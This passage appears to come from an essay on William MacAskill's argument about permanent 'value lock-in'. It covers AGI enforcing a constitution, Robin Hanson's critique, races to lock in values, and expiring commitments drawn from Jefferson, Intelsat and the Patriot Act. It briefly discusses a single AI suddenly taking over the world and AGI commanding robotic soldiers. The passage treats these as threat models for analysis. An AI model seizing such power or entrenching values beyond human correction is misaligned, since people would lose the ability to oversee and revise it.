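MacAskill argues that what people do now could have permanent effects, even if nothing in human history has been permanent so far. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still ends up in one slot. He thinks societies have kept changing largely because rulers die, can't determine what their successors will value, and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. Technology could remove each of these limits.

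MacAskill's main example involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can. A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and put it in charge of robotic soldiers and police. The power could store copies of the AGI in many places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had kept the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

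He describes other routes to permanence that don't require a single ruler. People who never died could keep their power, and parents or governments could design the values of the next generation. In space, star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever claimed them first could hold them indefinitely. He expects events this century to settle about a third of the present uncertainty about how good the future will be, mostly through things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He says he isn't confident that any of these events will happen.

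Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of the argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He thought values could plausibly become permanent only if a single AI suddenly became powerful enough to take over the world, and he doubted that this would happen. Even then, he expected the winner to face competition from aliens in about a billion years. Competition that distant hardly matters to anyone deciding now, but his doubt about a sudden takeover has more force. MacAskill's later essay offers several routes to lock-in that don't require one, but it still assumes that AGI is reasonably likely to arrive in our lifetimes and to make technology develop explosively. Someone who rejects that assumption has much less reason to expect lock-in soon.

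MacAskill's example of the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton is also less reassuring than he may have intended. They wrote most of *The Federalist* together to defend the Constitution, but by 1791 they disagreed about whether it allowed a national bank. An AGI that preserved the framers' outlook perfectly might have no settled answer about a case they never considered. It could still impose one, so this objection casts doubt on whether people could lock in what they meant, but not on whether they could lock in something.

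People who believe lock-in is close may rush, even if they are wrong. MacAskill notes that leaving one's values open can seem reckless to anyone who imagines fascists taking over later, and that fascists would have the same worry about democrats. In the invented example, any group that puts *h* above 0.36 does better to lock in its own target than to wait. But when one group prepares to do this, it raises *h* for all the others. Two groups could both rush to lock in targets they were only 60% sure of, although each would have preferred that they both wait. An agreement to wait would lower *h* for both, if each could check that the other was keeping it.

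### Commitments that expire

MacAskill writes in *Better Futures* (2025) that committing today to a particular vision of the future would be a great mistake. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a fixed time unless people vote to renew them. The term could be 20 years, or it could end once computers had done a certain amount of work, which would make sense if machines were producing a century of change in a few years. He thinks such limits especially suit decisions about AI rights and the resources of space, because people aren't yet wise enough to make those decisions permanently. He warns that he has not examined his suggestions in depth and expects many of them to prove misguided.

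In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. He based this figure on mortality tables, which showed that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in a little under 19 years, so the figure depends on how long people live.

MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements. After five years they began negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. According to MacAskill, other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because the first terms were temporary. Intelsat is encouraging but limited evidence, since no member could use a satellite network to stop the others from renegotiating.

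Madison made several of the best objections in his reply to Jefferson. He thought a government that had to be renewed so often would lose the respect that comes with age, that each renewal would stir up factions, and that the country might be left with no government if people failed to agree in time. An expiry date also makes it harder for people to rely on a commitment. Few students would spend three years training as carers if the town had promised to employ them for only two.

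An expiry date also doesn't guarantee that people will reconsider. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Legislators may have concluded that the powers worked, but agencies had also spent four years building their practices around them. More powerful technology could make this problem worse. Whoever holds power under a temporary arrangement may be able to use that time to ensure its renewal, as in MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity.

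The council could deal with part of this by choosing which commitments expire. A five-year limit suits the contract with the robot supplier, because the supplier will then have to persuade the town again. It is much less suitable for the promise not to abandon frail residents, who may be less able to defend it in five years. If the training school closes in the fourth year, voters will have little choice in the fifth, so the contract should require the town to keep the school open until the vote.
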